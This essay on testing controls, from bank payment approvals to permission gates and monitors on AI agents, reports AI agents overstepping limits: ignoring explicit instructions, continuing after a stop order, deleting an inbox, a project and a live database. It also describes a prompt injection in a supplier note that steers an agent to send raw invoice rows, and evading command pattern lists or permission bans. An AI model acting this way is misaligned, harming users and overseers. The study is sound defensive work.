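The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing these models. The committee blamed their complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks hard to compare and had eroded confidence in the capital figures. The version of the committee's *Definitions and application* in force since January 2023 records the removal.

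The Basel Committee's new capital formula starts from a measure of a bank's size and income, and can adjust it using ten years of the bank's own losses. With this adjustment, a bank with low past losses for its size needs less capital. But the Basel Committee (2024) lets national supervisors switch the adjustment off, in which case a bank that halves its losses gets no reduction in its capital requirement.

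Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, objected that the formula did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risk. This is a fair criticism for anyone who wants to reward good controls, because even with the adjustment switched on, a bank that adds a good control in 2026 will still have earlier losses in its ten-year average in 2035. But the old models could not reliably measure the benefit of a control against disasters either.

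Banks still have to collect the data. In September 2026 the EU published detailed standards on loss data and risk classification, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026).

### What twenty quiet years show

A bank that has never had a disaster may conclude that its controls work. If disasters strike at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n years without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

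3/n per year.

After 20 years without a disaster, the upper limit is 0.15 a year, so the bank's record is compatible with about one disaster every seven years. The bank would need 3,000 years without a disaster to show that they happen less than once in 1,000 years. The same rule gave the upper limit of about 1% for payments to individuals among Bangladesh Bank's 285 earlier orders.

Pooling data from many banks can lower the upper limit on the disaster rate. If 79 banks, the number in ORX's latest report, each went ten years without a disaster, the limit would be 3/790, or about one disaster per bank every 260 years. This assumes that the banks are alike and that their disasters are unrelated. In Chernobai and colleagues' 2008 analysis, fraud and other internal losses clustered in time more than their model predicted, so the second assumption is probably too generous.

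Showing that a particular control makes a difference takes even more data. Suppose the control cuts the rate of disasters at each bank from one every ten years to one every twenty. A researcher would need about 470 bank-years of data with the control and another 470 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction with the usual statistical test.

### Losses that leave no record

When a control works, there is no loss to record. The bank knows which payments it blocked, but adding them up can exaggerate the benefit. If a thief tries five times to send €50,000 from a customer's account and is blocked each time, the bank logs €250,000 of blocked fraud, although the account may have held only €50,000. Some blocked payments would also have failed anyway, as most of Citigroup's $81 trillion credit presumably would have.

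Organizations also put checks on the riskiest operations, so checked operations can have more losses than unchecked ones even when the checks work, as with strong authentication on European credit transfers.

Thieves who meet a new control often move to an easier target, which can make the control seem to prevent more fraud overall than it does. Suppose two similar banks each lose €10 million a year to fraud. One adds a control and its losses fall to €5 million, but thieves shift €3 million of that fraud to the other bank, whose losses rise to €13 million. The two banks' losses now differ by €8 million, but the control reduced total fraud by only €2 million.

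### Before and after a new rule

Comparing losses before and after a new rule avoids the need to find a similar bank, but other things change at the same time. Chernobai and colleagues found that the number of operational losses at American financial firms fell sharply after 2001. They suggest banks may have improved their controls because regulators were planning capital charges for operational losses. But Congress also passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened rules on financial reporting and internal control, and the data can't cleanly separate the effects of the two.

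Losses also take time to discover. About half of the events in the data lasted up to 20 months, and a quarter lasted roughly four years or more. If a bank introduces a control in January 2025 and, at the end of 2026, counts the losses that began in each year, it will probably find a fall even if the control does nothing, because some recent losses haven't been discovered yet. Chernobai and colleagues therefore left out losses that began after 2003, although they extracted the data in 2007. They judged that late discovery was unlikely to explain the fall after 2001.

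The comparison is much stronger if it includes a group that the rule didn't affect. If losses fall by 20% at the banks covered by a rule and by 15% at similar firms it doesn't cover, something other than the rule probably caused most of the fall. Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang used this design in *Business complexity and risk management* to study the loosening of US rules between 1996 and 1999, which let banks expand further into other financial businesses. Operational risk rose at the banks that the old limits had held back, compared with other banks and with firms that had never faced those limits.

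The study is good evidence that more complex businesses have more operational losses, and the researchers found signs of managerial failure behind those losses. They did not test any particular control, but a regulator could use the same design to test a new approval rule by introducing it at some banks a year before the others. Britain's refund rule could not be studied this way because it applied to every provider on the same day.

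### Just above and just below a threshold

A payment of €9,990 is much like one of €10,010, but only the larger one needs a second approval if a bank's threshold is €10,000. If the bank loses less on payments just above the threshold than on those just below it, the approval is the likely reason.

This comparison works only if nobody chooses amounts to avoid the check. Thieves who know the threshold will ask for €9,990, which raises losses below it and makes the approval look more effective than it is. A bank should therefore first check whether requests bunch just below the threshold, as the procurement researchers did. Carril's study of American federal contracts used a change in the threshold, which lets a researcher compare contracts of the same size under both rules.

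The method also needs a lot of payments. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and approval would stop half of that fraud, a bank needs about 470,000 payments on each side of the approval threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A large bank might have that many between €9,000 and €11,000, but no bank is likely to have enough near €50 million.

A bank could deal with the bunching by requiring approval for a random half of payments between €5,000 and €15,000. Thieves could not then avoid the check by asking for slightly less, and the checked and unchecked payments would otherwise be similar. During the trial, half of the payments between €10,000 and €15,000 would lose a check, while half of those between €5,000 and €10,000 would gain one. The bank could limit the risk by excluding payments to new payees and any others it already considers suspicious from the trial.

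### Firms with and without losses

*The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions* (Chernobai, Jorion and Yu, 2011) used public loss data from 1980 to 2005 and traced most operational losses to a breakdown of internal control. Firms that had losses tended to be younger and more complex, with a higher risk of defaulting on their debts. Their chief executives also held more stock options and received larger bonuses relative to salary.

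The share of losses traced to weak control doesn't show how much weak control raises the risk of loss. Investigators can find a control that should have stopped almost any loss, and they never examine firms that had equally weak controls but better luck. The comparison between firms is better evidence because it includes firms without losses, but age, complexity and executive pay are only indirect signs of how well a firm controls its operations.

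*The Determinants of Operational Risk in Financial Institutions*, an earlier presentation (Chernobai, Jorion and Yu, 2009), came closer to measuring oversight directly. Firms with a higher proportion of auditors on the board were less likely to suffer fraud, while board independence made no significant difference. The test compared only 23 firms that had losses with 242 that had none, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Larger firms also had more recorded losses, perhaps partly because journalists and regulators watch them more closely.

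Confidential data that banks report to supervisors avoid the publicity problem, but other differences between firms remain. *Workforce Policies and Operational Risk* (2022) used such data for large American banks and found that those with socially responsible workforce policies had lower operational losses per dollar of assets. This held for rare, severe losses as well as small, frequent ones. Better-treated staff may make fewer mistakes or have less reason to steal. But well-managed banks may both treat their staff well and have good payment controls. A study comparing banks with and without dual control would face the same difficulty.

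### What fraud examiners report

The largest survey on specific controls is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) from the ACFE, a professional association of fraud examiners. It covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organization they worked for, and compares the median loss at organizations with and without each of 18 controls.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
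|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
| Data monitoring and analysis | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% |

All 18 controls were associated with lower losses, by 37% on average. The list doesn't include payment limits or dual approval. Management review is probably the closest control on the list.

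The result for codes of conduct is a reason to be cautious about comparing losses with and without a control. Having a code doesn't involve checking payments, yet it appears to reduce losses as much as surprise audits do. A more likely explanation is that the 12% of organizations without a code were badly run in other ways. They were often small, but size alone can't explain the gap, because the median loss at organizations with fewer than 100 employees was $126,000, compared with $104,000 overall. The comparison also takes one control at a time, so if the same companies have audits, monitoring and compulsory holidays, it attributes the combined effect of all three to each one.

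Another problem is that the sample excludes companies where a control prevented fraud completely. The ACFE asked each examiner about the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations where the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. Every organization in the survey had therefore suffered a fraud.

A control can even look harmful in such a sample. Suppose a company without surprise audits would suffer frauds of $20,000, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $1 million. The median is $100,000. If audits deterred the two smallest, the median would rise to $200,000, although the company would lose less in total. Audits can also look more effective than they are, because uncovering small thefts that nobody would otherwise have noticed lowers the median without preventing anything.

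Medians also barely reflect the largest frauds, which account for most of the money lost. The average loss in the survey was $1,457,000, about 14 times the median, even after the ACFE reduced the most extreme values. A control could halve the median loss and have almost no effect on total losses.

The examiners also named a lack of controls as the main weakness in 33% of the frauds and an override of existing controls in 19%. These percentages can't be used to judge whether a missing control is more dangerous than an overridden one, because nobody knows how often each occurs without a fraud.

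### Measuring the gate itself

A bank can learn much sooner whether its checkers catch bad payments than whether its losses have fallen. Several measures come from records it already keeps.

The rejection rate is the easiest measure to calculate, but as with the change boards, it doesn't show what share of the bad cases the check stops. Checkers who reject 1% of payments may be catching nearly all of the wrong ones, but if 5% of payments are wrong, they are missing at least four-fifths of them.

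The override rate measures how often people bypass the gate, although a high rate may only mean that the rules don't fit the work, as in the Norwegian hospitals. A bank should also add up the value of the overridden payments, since overriding one €50 million payment matters more than overriding a hundred €500 payments.

Time per decision can reveal rubber-stamping. A checker who approves a payment in two seconds cannot have compared five fields with an invoice. A longer time doesn't show that the checker was careful, because they may have spent most of it on something else, such as a phone call. The measure also stops working if the bank sets a minimum time, since staff can wait before clicking.

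Near misses, such as the $6 billion that Citigroup almost moved by mistake, show which errors got past the authorization gate before something else stopped them. But the number recorded depends on people's willingness to report them. If a bank stops punishing staff for admitting mistakes, its recorded near misses may double even as its operations get safer.

None of these measures gives the miss rate, the share of wrong payments that the check lets through. To calculate it, the bank has to know how many wrong payments there were, and the most direct way to know is to plant some.

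1. A small team creates false payments of several kinds, such as a mistyped amount, a forged invoice and a new account number for an old supplier.
2. The system mixes them into the checkers' normal work.
3. A separate hard block stops any planted payment that a checker approves, so no money leaves the bank.
4. The team counts how many planted payments of each kind the checkers caught.

Suppose checkers catch 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 real ones in the same month. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors, and about 10 got through. Allowing for chance in the test, the number missed is probably between 5 and 16. The bank can then decide whether another approver would be worth the cost.

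The nursing trial described earlier shows why planting known errors is better than counting catches in ordinary records. If a hospital's records showed 66 errors caught one month and 78 the next, it couldn't tell whether the checking had improved or the nurses preparing the drugs had become careless. The researchers knew how many errors they had planted, so they could tell that pairs who checked separately did better than lone nurses.

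Checkers who know that errors have been planted, or who suddenly encounter one in every ten payments, will probably look harder than they do when errors are rare, so the bank should plant few at a time and spread them over the year. The people who design the errors may also fail to think of what a real thief would do. Testing the checkers covers only payments that reach them, so the team should also try to bypass them with payments just below the threshold, a series of small payments, and the emergency procedure.

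If checkers catch all 100 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 3% under the 3/n rule. But 100 tests at €5 each cost €500 in checkers' time, while judging the control by actual disasters could take hundreds of bank-years of observation.

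## Approval gates on today's AI agents

Researchers have run similar tests on people who approve AI agents' actions, mixing harmful requests in with ordinary ones. Reviewers approved between 24% and 86% of the harmful requests, depending on the test and on what they saw on screen.

The gate works much like the one in a bank's payment portal. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software around the agent checks it against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it, or holds it until a person answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products held some actions for a person's approval in April 2026.

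### How coding agents sort actions

A coding agent fixing a bug in a payment app might read some files, edit one, run the tests and delete a temporary folder. Whether it has to ask the developer before each step depends on the product. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) compared the default settings of six coding agents.

| Agent | Changing files in the project | Using files elsewhere on the computer | Sandbox around commands |
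|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask | Optional |
| Codex | Allow | Ask to read, forbid changes | On, but the user can waive it |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Forbid | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | On, but the user can waive it |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Forbid | Optional |

A sandbox limits which files a command can reach. The six products set the approval threshold at different points, since three allow an edit to the project without approval and the others require approval first.

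The rules in the two middle columns apply only to the agents' built-in file tools. Agents can also run operating system commands, which those rules don't cover. Five of the six products therefore check each command against a list of patterns, which ranges from 10 rules in OpenCode to about 150 in Claude Code. A pattern matches the wording of a command rather than its effect, so an agent that isn't allowed to delete a file with the usual command can often delete it with a line of Python.

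Some systems set the tiers by location. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which runs agents for scientific computing, an agent can read files and edit those in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before it submits a job or writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because that directory holds the agent's own configuration and an unchecked edit there could change the agent's permissions. A bank requires a second person to approve new user accounts for the same reason.

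The AI company Anthropic has since changed the default in Claude Code. Previously, every file change and command needed approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In auto mode, Claude makes most of these decisions for the user, and safeguards monitor actions before they run. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but Enterprise customers still have to switch it on.

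The change weakens one of Wang, Li and Tian's main arguments for keeping people involved, that no product they examined relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Their other main argument still holds. Some decisions depend on facts only the user knows, such as whether an old folder contains the only copy of something.

### Tiers and ceilings in recent proposals

Surapani and colleagues propose three tiers. For low-risk reading, the agent holds a narrow permission and the system logs each use. For medium-risk operations, the server that holds the data checks the authority of both the agent and the user. For external messages, changes to permissions, payments, deletions and software deployments, the user must give fresh approval, even after agreeing to the task as a whole. They require this because a call that was valid as the first step of a task may not be valid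 as the fiftieth, by which time the user may have changed the instructions.

*AESP* (2026), a design for agents that spend money, uses controls similar to a bank's. A spending policy can cap each payment, restrict the hours, list the permitted recipients, require a review of first payments and limit the total. A payment that satisfies any one active policy goes through automatically, and the rest go to a person. The effective limit is therefore that of the loosest active policy. If a user has an everyday policy with a €100 cap and forgets to switch off an emergency policy with a €5,000 cap, the agent can make an ordinary payment of €3,000 without the user's approval.

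In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Irene Aldridge and Steve Krawciw combine κ, the cap on a single action described earlier, with K, a cap on the total over a recent period. Suppose κ is $200, K is $2,000 a day, and a faulty customer-service agent starts giving everyone a $150 refund. Each refund is below κ, but the fourteenth would bring the day's total to $2,100, so the software stops the agent from acting alone until someone has reviewed it.

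Aldridge and Krawciw propose that the company assign a severity score to actions without a price, such as suspending an account. They also want people outside the team that builds the agent to set both ceilings, and the company to watch the total across all agents that use the same underlying model. Ten agents with the same fault could together give away $20,000 a day without any of them exceeding its own limit.

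Aldridge and Krawciw give a case that the ceilings would have missed. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and awarded him $812.02. The chatbot had not paid or booked anything, so there was no action to compare with κ. Aldridge and Krawciw would count what a customer might foreseeably do in reliance on the agent's words. That makes sense legally but would be hard to automate, because the software would have to estimate the potential cost of each sentence before sending it.

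### How often people stop a dangerous command

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

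Anthropic also measured the miss rate directly by showing testers disguised dangerous commands. The company blog Hyrax reports that the testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. The share they stopped fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier model that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline over the session.

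Suppose an agent makes 100,000 requests and one in 1,000 is dangerous. At those rates, users would stop about 14 of the 100 dangerous requests, while the classifier would stop 89. A person who then reviewed the nearly 100,000 requests the classifier had passed would probably catch one or two of the remaining 11 dangerous ones.

Anthropic built the classifier, ran the test, and benefits when agents work longer without interruption. A full comparison also needs the share of harmless commands each reviewer blocks, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, the gap is so large that a fairer test is unlikely to reverse it for this kind of command.

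People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject many plans over taste rather than safety, but they must at least be reading them.

### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

Even an attentive reviewer can miss a problem that isn't visible in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals.

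1. The agent reads a note from a supplier, in which an attacker has hidden instructions.
2. Following those instructions, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file a step earlier. A counter can add up the parts of a payment that a thief has split, because each part is a small version of the same harm, but it can't add up the agent's steps because they are of different kinds.

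Most systems put reading in the lowest tier, but reading from several sources can also do harm. Surapani and colleagues note that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that no single source reveals.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen would help. They gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests to approve or deny, half of them malicious, for 960 decisions in all. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

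| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

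In the invoice example, the last screen quoted the user's instruction and showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, but the reviewer had to notice that the two conflicted.

Most of the improvement between the first screen and the last, 22.5 of 31 percentage points, came from giving people the facts in a log. Arranging the same facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points after adjustment for differences between scenarios, but the benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the two screens did equally badly, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each.

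The fuller screen also has drawbacks, which matter more when attacks are rare. If 100 of the same 100,000 requests were unsafe, then at the measured rates, moving from the first screen to the last would stop 31 more unsafe requests. Reviewers would also refuse about 5,800 more legitimate ones and spend roughly 470 more hours reviewing. That is about 190 wrong refusals for each additional attack stopped, which could be worthwhile for payments and deletions but hardly for routine edits. The real figures would differ, since reviewers are probably less alert when attacks are rare.

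Hossain and colleagues also let software make the decision. Their monitor records every tool call and which files each new file came from. Before a file leaves, the monitor compares the file's history with the user's instruction. It blocks the action if the two conflict, or if the record is too incomplete to tell.

The researchers tested the monitor on two agents using small language models under attack. The first agent carried out the harmful action in 52 of 120 runs without the monitor and in 6 with it, while the second agent's count fell from 58 to 7. With the monitor, each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. These figures come from only 24 attack scenarios, run repeatedly, so they don't predict how well the monitor would protect a stronger agent in a real company. The monitor also depends heavily on complete records. When the researchers removed some of them, the share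 of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77%.

### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce the number of requests is to let users set permissions once, before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives. The study's 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

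One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | User decides every action | Model decides what to ask | User writes rules in advance |
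|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the share of excess actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with the rules than with case-by-case approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with the arrangement that used the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan first assigned participants to the groups at random, then recruited 19 more for the rules group alone. Among the 94 randomly assigned participants, the gap between the rules and case-by-case approval was 25 points, so the later recruits did not create it.

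The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to themselves. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 at the time, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

When asked, participants in the rules group approved 67% of the excess actions, compared with 40% in the case-by-case group. Selection explains part of that gap, because people who had chosen "never" didn't get the requests, but it doesn't explain all of it. Ten of the 35 participants in the rules group had ruled out access to private information, yet the assistant still read private messages for 19 of the 35 (54%), compared with 35% in the case-by-case group. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the rules group received fewer requests. Perhaps having written a rule made people feel they had already been careful, but the study can't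 show this.

In the second group, the model sent all seven excess actions to the user for approval, along with three of the 11 necessary ones. Users then approved 46% of the excess actions. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven excess actions, but also the three necessary ones.

However, approving an action outside the assigned task isn't always a mistake. Yan counted all such actions as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. The study is good evidence that people don't hold an agent to its original task, but weaker evidence that they would approve something harmful.

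Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to a particular recipient. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying another 115, however, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If so, a system that learned from approvals would turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule. A safer version would learn only from requests the user had taken some time over, and would exclude payments and deletions.

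### Incidents with coding agents

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox. It continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text that the model was supposed to follow, and nothing outside the model held the deletions for her approval.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described weaknesses or demonstrations of attacks. In 56 of the 290, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction, either because it ignored the instruction or because the model had lost it from working memory during a long session.

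Failures in user review contributed to 105 of the reported incidents. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, a setting known as YOLO mode. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do. A few involved both. These counts don't measure how well review works when it takes place, because a user who denies a dangerous command has no incident to report.

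In several of the reports, an exception stayed in place after it was no longer needed. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues also show a Codex request to change one word in one file. If the user approves it and chooses not to be asked again about that editing command, the approval would also cover later edits to other files.

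In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. Wang, Li and Tian attribute this to overly broad sandbox settings, which let the agent change live data during a development task. An approval request might have helped, but the agent didn't need access to the live database.

### Reviewing effects before they become permanent

Zhong and colleagues propose to let agents run most commands without asking and to make the results reversible. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the computer's files.

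1. The agent runs a command, and YoloFS stores the changes separately, leaving the original files as they were.
2. YoloFS shows the agent which files the command changed, so that the agent can undo a mistake and try again.
3. If a command tries to read something sensitive, such as a login key, YoloFS stops it and asks the user, because nobody can make the agent unread a secret.
4. At the end, the user sees a list of all the changes and accepts or discards them.

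Suppose the agent builds a program that includes a component written by an attacker. An ordinary approval request would show the user a harmless-looking build command, whereas YoloFS would show that the command was trying to read a login key.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the task, but the user still had to decide whether to accept them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user.

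Users could also start approving the final list of changes without reading it, especially if it runs to hundreds of files. But one review per task is closer to approving a plan, which users do seem to read, than to answering dozens of separate requests. The method works only for changes that the computer can hold back. An email or a bank transfer takes effect outside the computer, so someone or something still has to check it before it is sent.

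## What carries over to formally verified gates on AI actions

For this last check, a verified gate uses a proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects a mathematical argument. The agent can send the email or the transfer only if it supplies a proof that the action meets a stated safety rule.

### A proof checker in place of a second person

In the travel example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent must keep to a €2,000 budget and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. One hotel that has no rating pays the agency commission.

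1. The agent asks to book that hotel and submits a proposed proof.
2. The gate itself works out what the agent has to prove, here that every booked hotel will have a rating of 7 or more and that spending will stay within €2,000.
3. The checker examines the proof. The statement is false, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't run.
4. The agent requests a rating, and the hotel gets a 5. The agent asks again, but the gate returns the recorded 5.

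A person could apply the same rule, but less consistently. The testers who reviewed Claude Code's requests caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, whereas a proof checker examines every request the same way. Nobody can rush it by impersonating the chief financial officer. It also checks the instruction itself, so a falsified web page like the one at Bybit would not affect it.

However, the gate can only test the rule it was given against the facts in its records. If the contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent can prove that every booking complies and still book the hotel for the wrong dates. If a hotel charge that never reaches the gate's records takes the family over €2,000, the proof that spending is within that limit is still valid for the recorded charges. Ciliberto and colleagues' guarantee therefore extends to the real world only if two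 conditions hold, which they call adequacy (the rule covers what the parties want) and fidelity (the records describe the world correctly). *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, adds that a gate can also fail because of stale evidence or a defect in the checker.

Some rules also depend on a judgment. An AI model that both parties chose in advance rates the hotel, and the proof assumes the rating is correct. A hotel could write its description to win a high rating.

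Proofs also differ in strength. Suppose €50 of the budget is left, and a €40 booking may carry a fee of up to €20. Ciliberto and colleagues' gate requires a proof that covers every possible fee, so it refuses the booking. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) instead uses a solver to look for values that make the action consistent with the safety rules. If the fee is left open, the solver can set it to zero, and the gate allows the booking. The two tests are guaranteed to agree only when the gate knows every value.

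The stricter test will sometimes block a harmless action, since the hotel may not charge a fee. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that this is worthwhile, because an agent can revise a refused action but often can't undo a wrong one. This argument is convincing for a hotel booking, but less so for an urgent repair to a payment system.

### Five incidents against provable rules

The incidents in earlier sections allow a rough test of what such a gate would have achieved. The table lists rules that software could have checked at the time.

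| Incident | Rule | Would it have stopped the loss? | Did the machine have the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2022 | The basket's total value is at most $4 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Citibank and Revlon, 2020 | The money leaving the bank is no more than the interest due | Yes | Yes, if someone had linked the two figures |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | The order has valid SWIFT credentials | No | Yes |
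| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | The customer has confirmed any payment to an individual by a separate route | Yes | No, somebody had to ask |
| Arup, 2024 | An authorized employee entered the transfer | No | Yes |
| Arup, 2024 | The real chief financial officer requested the transfer | Yes | No, somebody had to ask |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | New program code works safely with the content files that exist when it is released | No, the faulty file came later | Yes |
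| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The program never reads outside its permitted memory, whatever a content file contains | Yes | Yes |

The Citigroup rule works only if it checks the right figure. With the price feed down, one field on the trader's screen showed minus $58 million. A proof that this figure was below $4 billion would have been correct, and the basket would have gone through. The rule therefore also has to require a valid price or use the correct total shown in other fields.

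Ordinary software can enforce both the Citigroup rule and the Revlon rule without a mathematical proof, because each only requires comparing two numbers. Citigroup's New York desk already had the cap. For these losses, a hard block would have worked as well as a verified gate, at far less expense.

A proof would have added more at CrowdStrike. According to CrowdStrike, the definition of its new file type listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. In tests and in the early files, the 21st field accepted any value, so the program never tried to read the missing input. The July file required a specific value there, and the program read past the end of its list. Testing more files of the earlier kind would not have exposed the fault, but an attempt to prove the program safe for every possible file would have failed until someone fixed the fault. But the proof would have had to cover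 the program's actual behaviour. CrowdStrike's validator passed the July file because it relied on the definition with 21 inputs, and a proof that the file matched that definition would also have succeeded.

At Bangladesh Bank and Arup, the legitimacy of the payments depended on whether the right person had really asked for them, and no record in the computer systems showed this. A rule can still limit the damage. Arup's 15 transfers averaged HK$13.3 million. If the receiving accounts were new to the company, a weekly cap of HK$20 million on payments to new accounts would have held a second transfer of that size in the same week.

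These rules are much easier to name afterwards than in advance. Citigroup's London desk had other hard blocks, but none on the total. The five cases are also famous failures rather than a representative sample, so they don't show what share of losses a verified gate would prevent.

Tests of AI agents that spend money show a similar pattern. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) describes a genuine seller that delivers its service but charges 30% above its listed price. Every identity check passes, as at Bangladesh Bank. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), 112 of 141 recorded scam events were repeat charges or charges above the listed price. A gate could catch both by comparing each charge with past receipts and the price list, again without a complicated proof.

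### Harm without a common unit

A bank can cap the total of a series of payments, but an agent's deletions, emails and password changes don't add up in the same way.

A gate could limit an AI agent's actions using the severity scores from *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*. Suppose a company gives a deletion 2 points and a disclosure 5, with a daily ceiling of 20. The gate then treats ten deletions as equal to four disclosures, even if no one at the company considers them equally harmful. The ceiling would still slow down a faulty agent, but a proof that the agent stayed within it is weak evidence of how much harm the agent did.

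Another approach is to ban dangerous combinations of permissions, which doesn't require a common unit. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent starts with few permissions and can borrow others for a limited time. Each loan uses part of a budget that refills gradually, and it uses more when the agent's permissions are more powerful. Some combinations are forbidden no matter how much of the budget is left. A company might forbid an agent to have both access to customer records and permission to send outside email at the same time.

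An agent could try to get around that ban by reading the records, giving up access to them and then borrowing the email permission. Preventing this requires limits that depend on the agent's past actions as well as its current permissions, and the proposal includes such limits. But someone still has to foresee which combinations are dangerous.

### Actions nobody can take back

Fedwire payments are final, but people who lose money through them can sometimes recover it by other means. An appeals court helped Citibank recover money it had mistakenly sent to Revlon's lenders, and rejected what it called a "huge windfall" for them, according to Mayer Brown (2022). British banks refund most customers who are deceived into making payments. Refunds work because any €1,000 can replace another, but a court can't remove a competitor's knowledge of a leaked design.

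A waiting period can make some AI actions reversible. If an agent asks to delete 1,000 customer accounts, the company could hide them for a day before deleting them. Customers who can't log in would complain, and staff could restore the accounts. Delaying an email is less useful because nobody outside the company can see it and object during the wait, so someone inside has to read it.

Waiting also makes the proof harder. Suppose an agent with €500 left proves that a €400 payment fits its budget, and the payment waits overnight. If a €200 subscription renews in the meantime, the payment no longer fits. The gate must either recheck just before the payment or require a proof that covers everything that could change during the wait. Ciliberto and colleagues use such a proof, which has to cover more possibilities as the wait gets longer.

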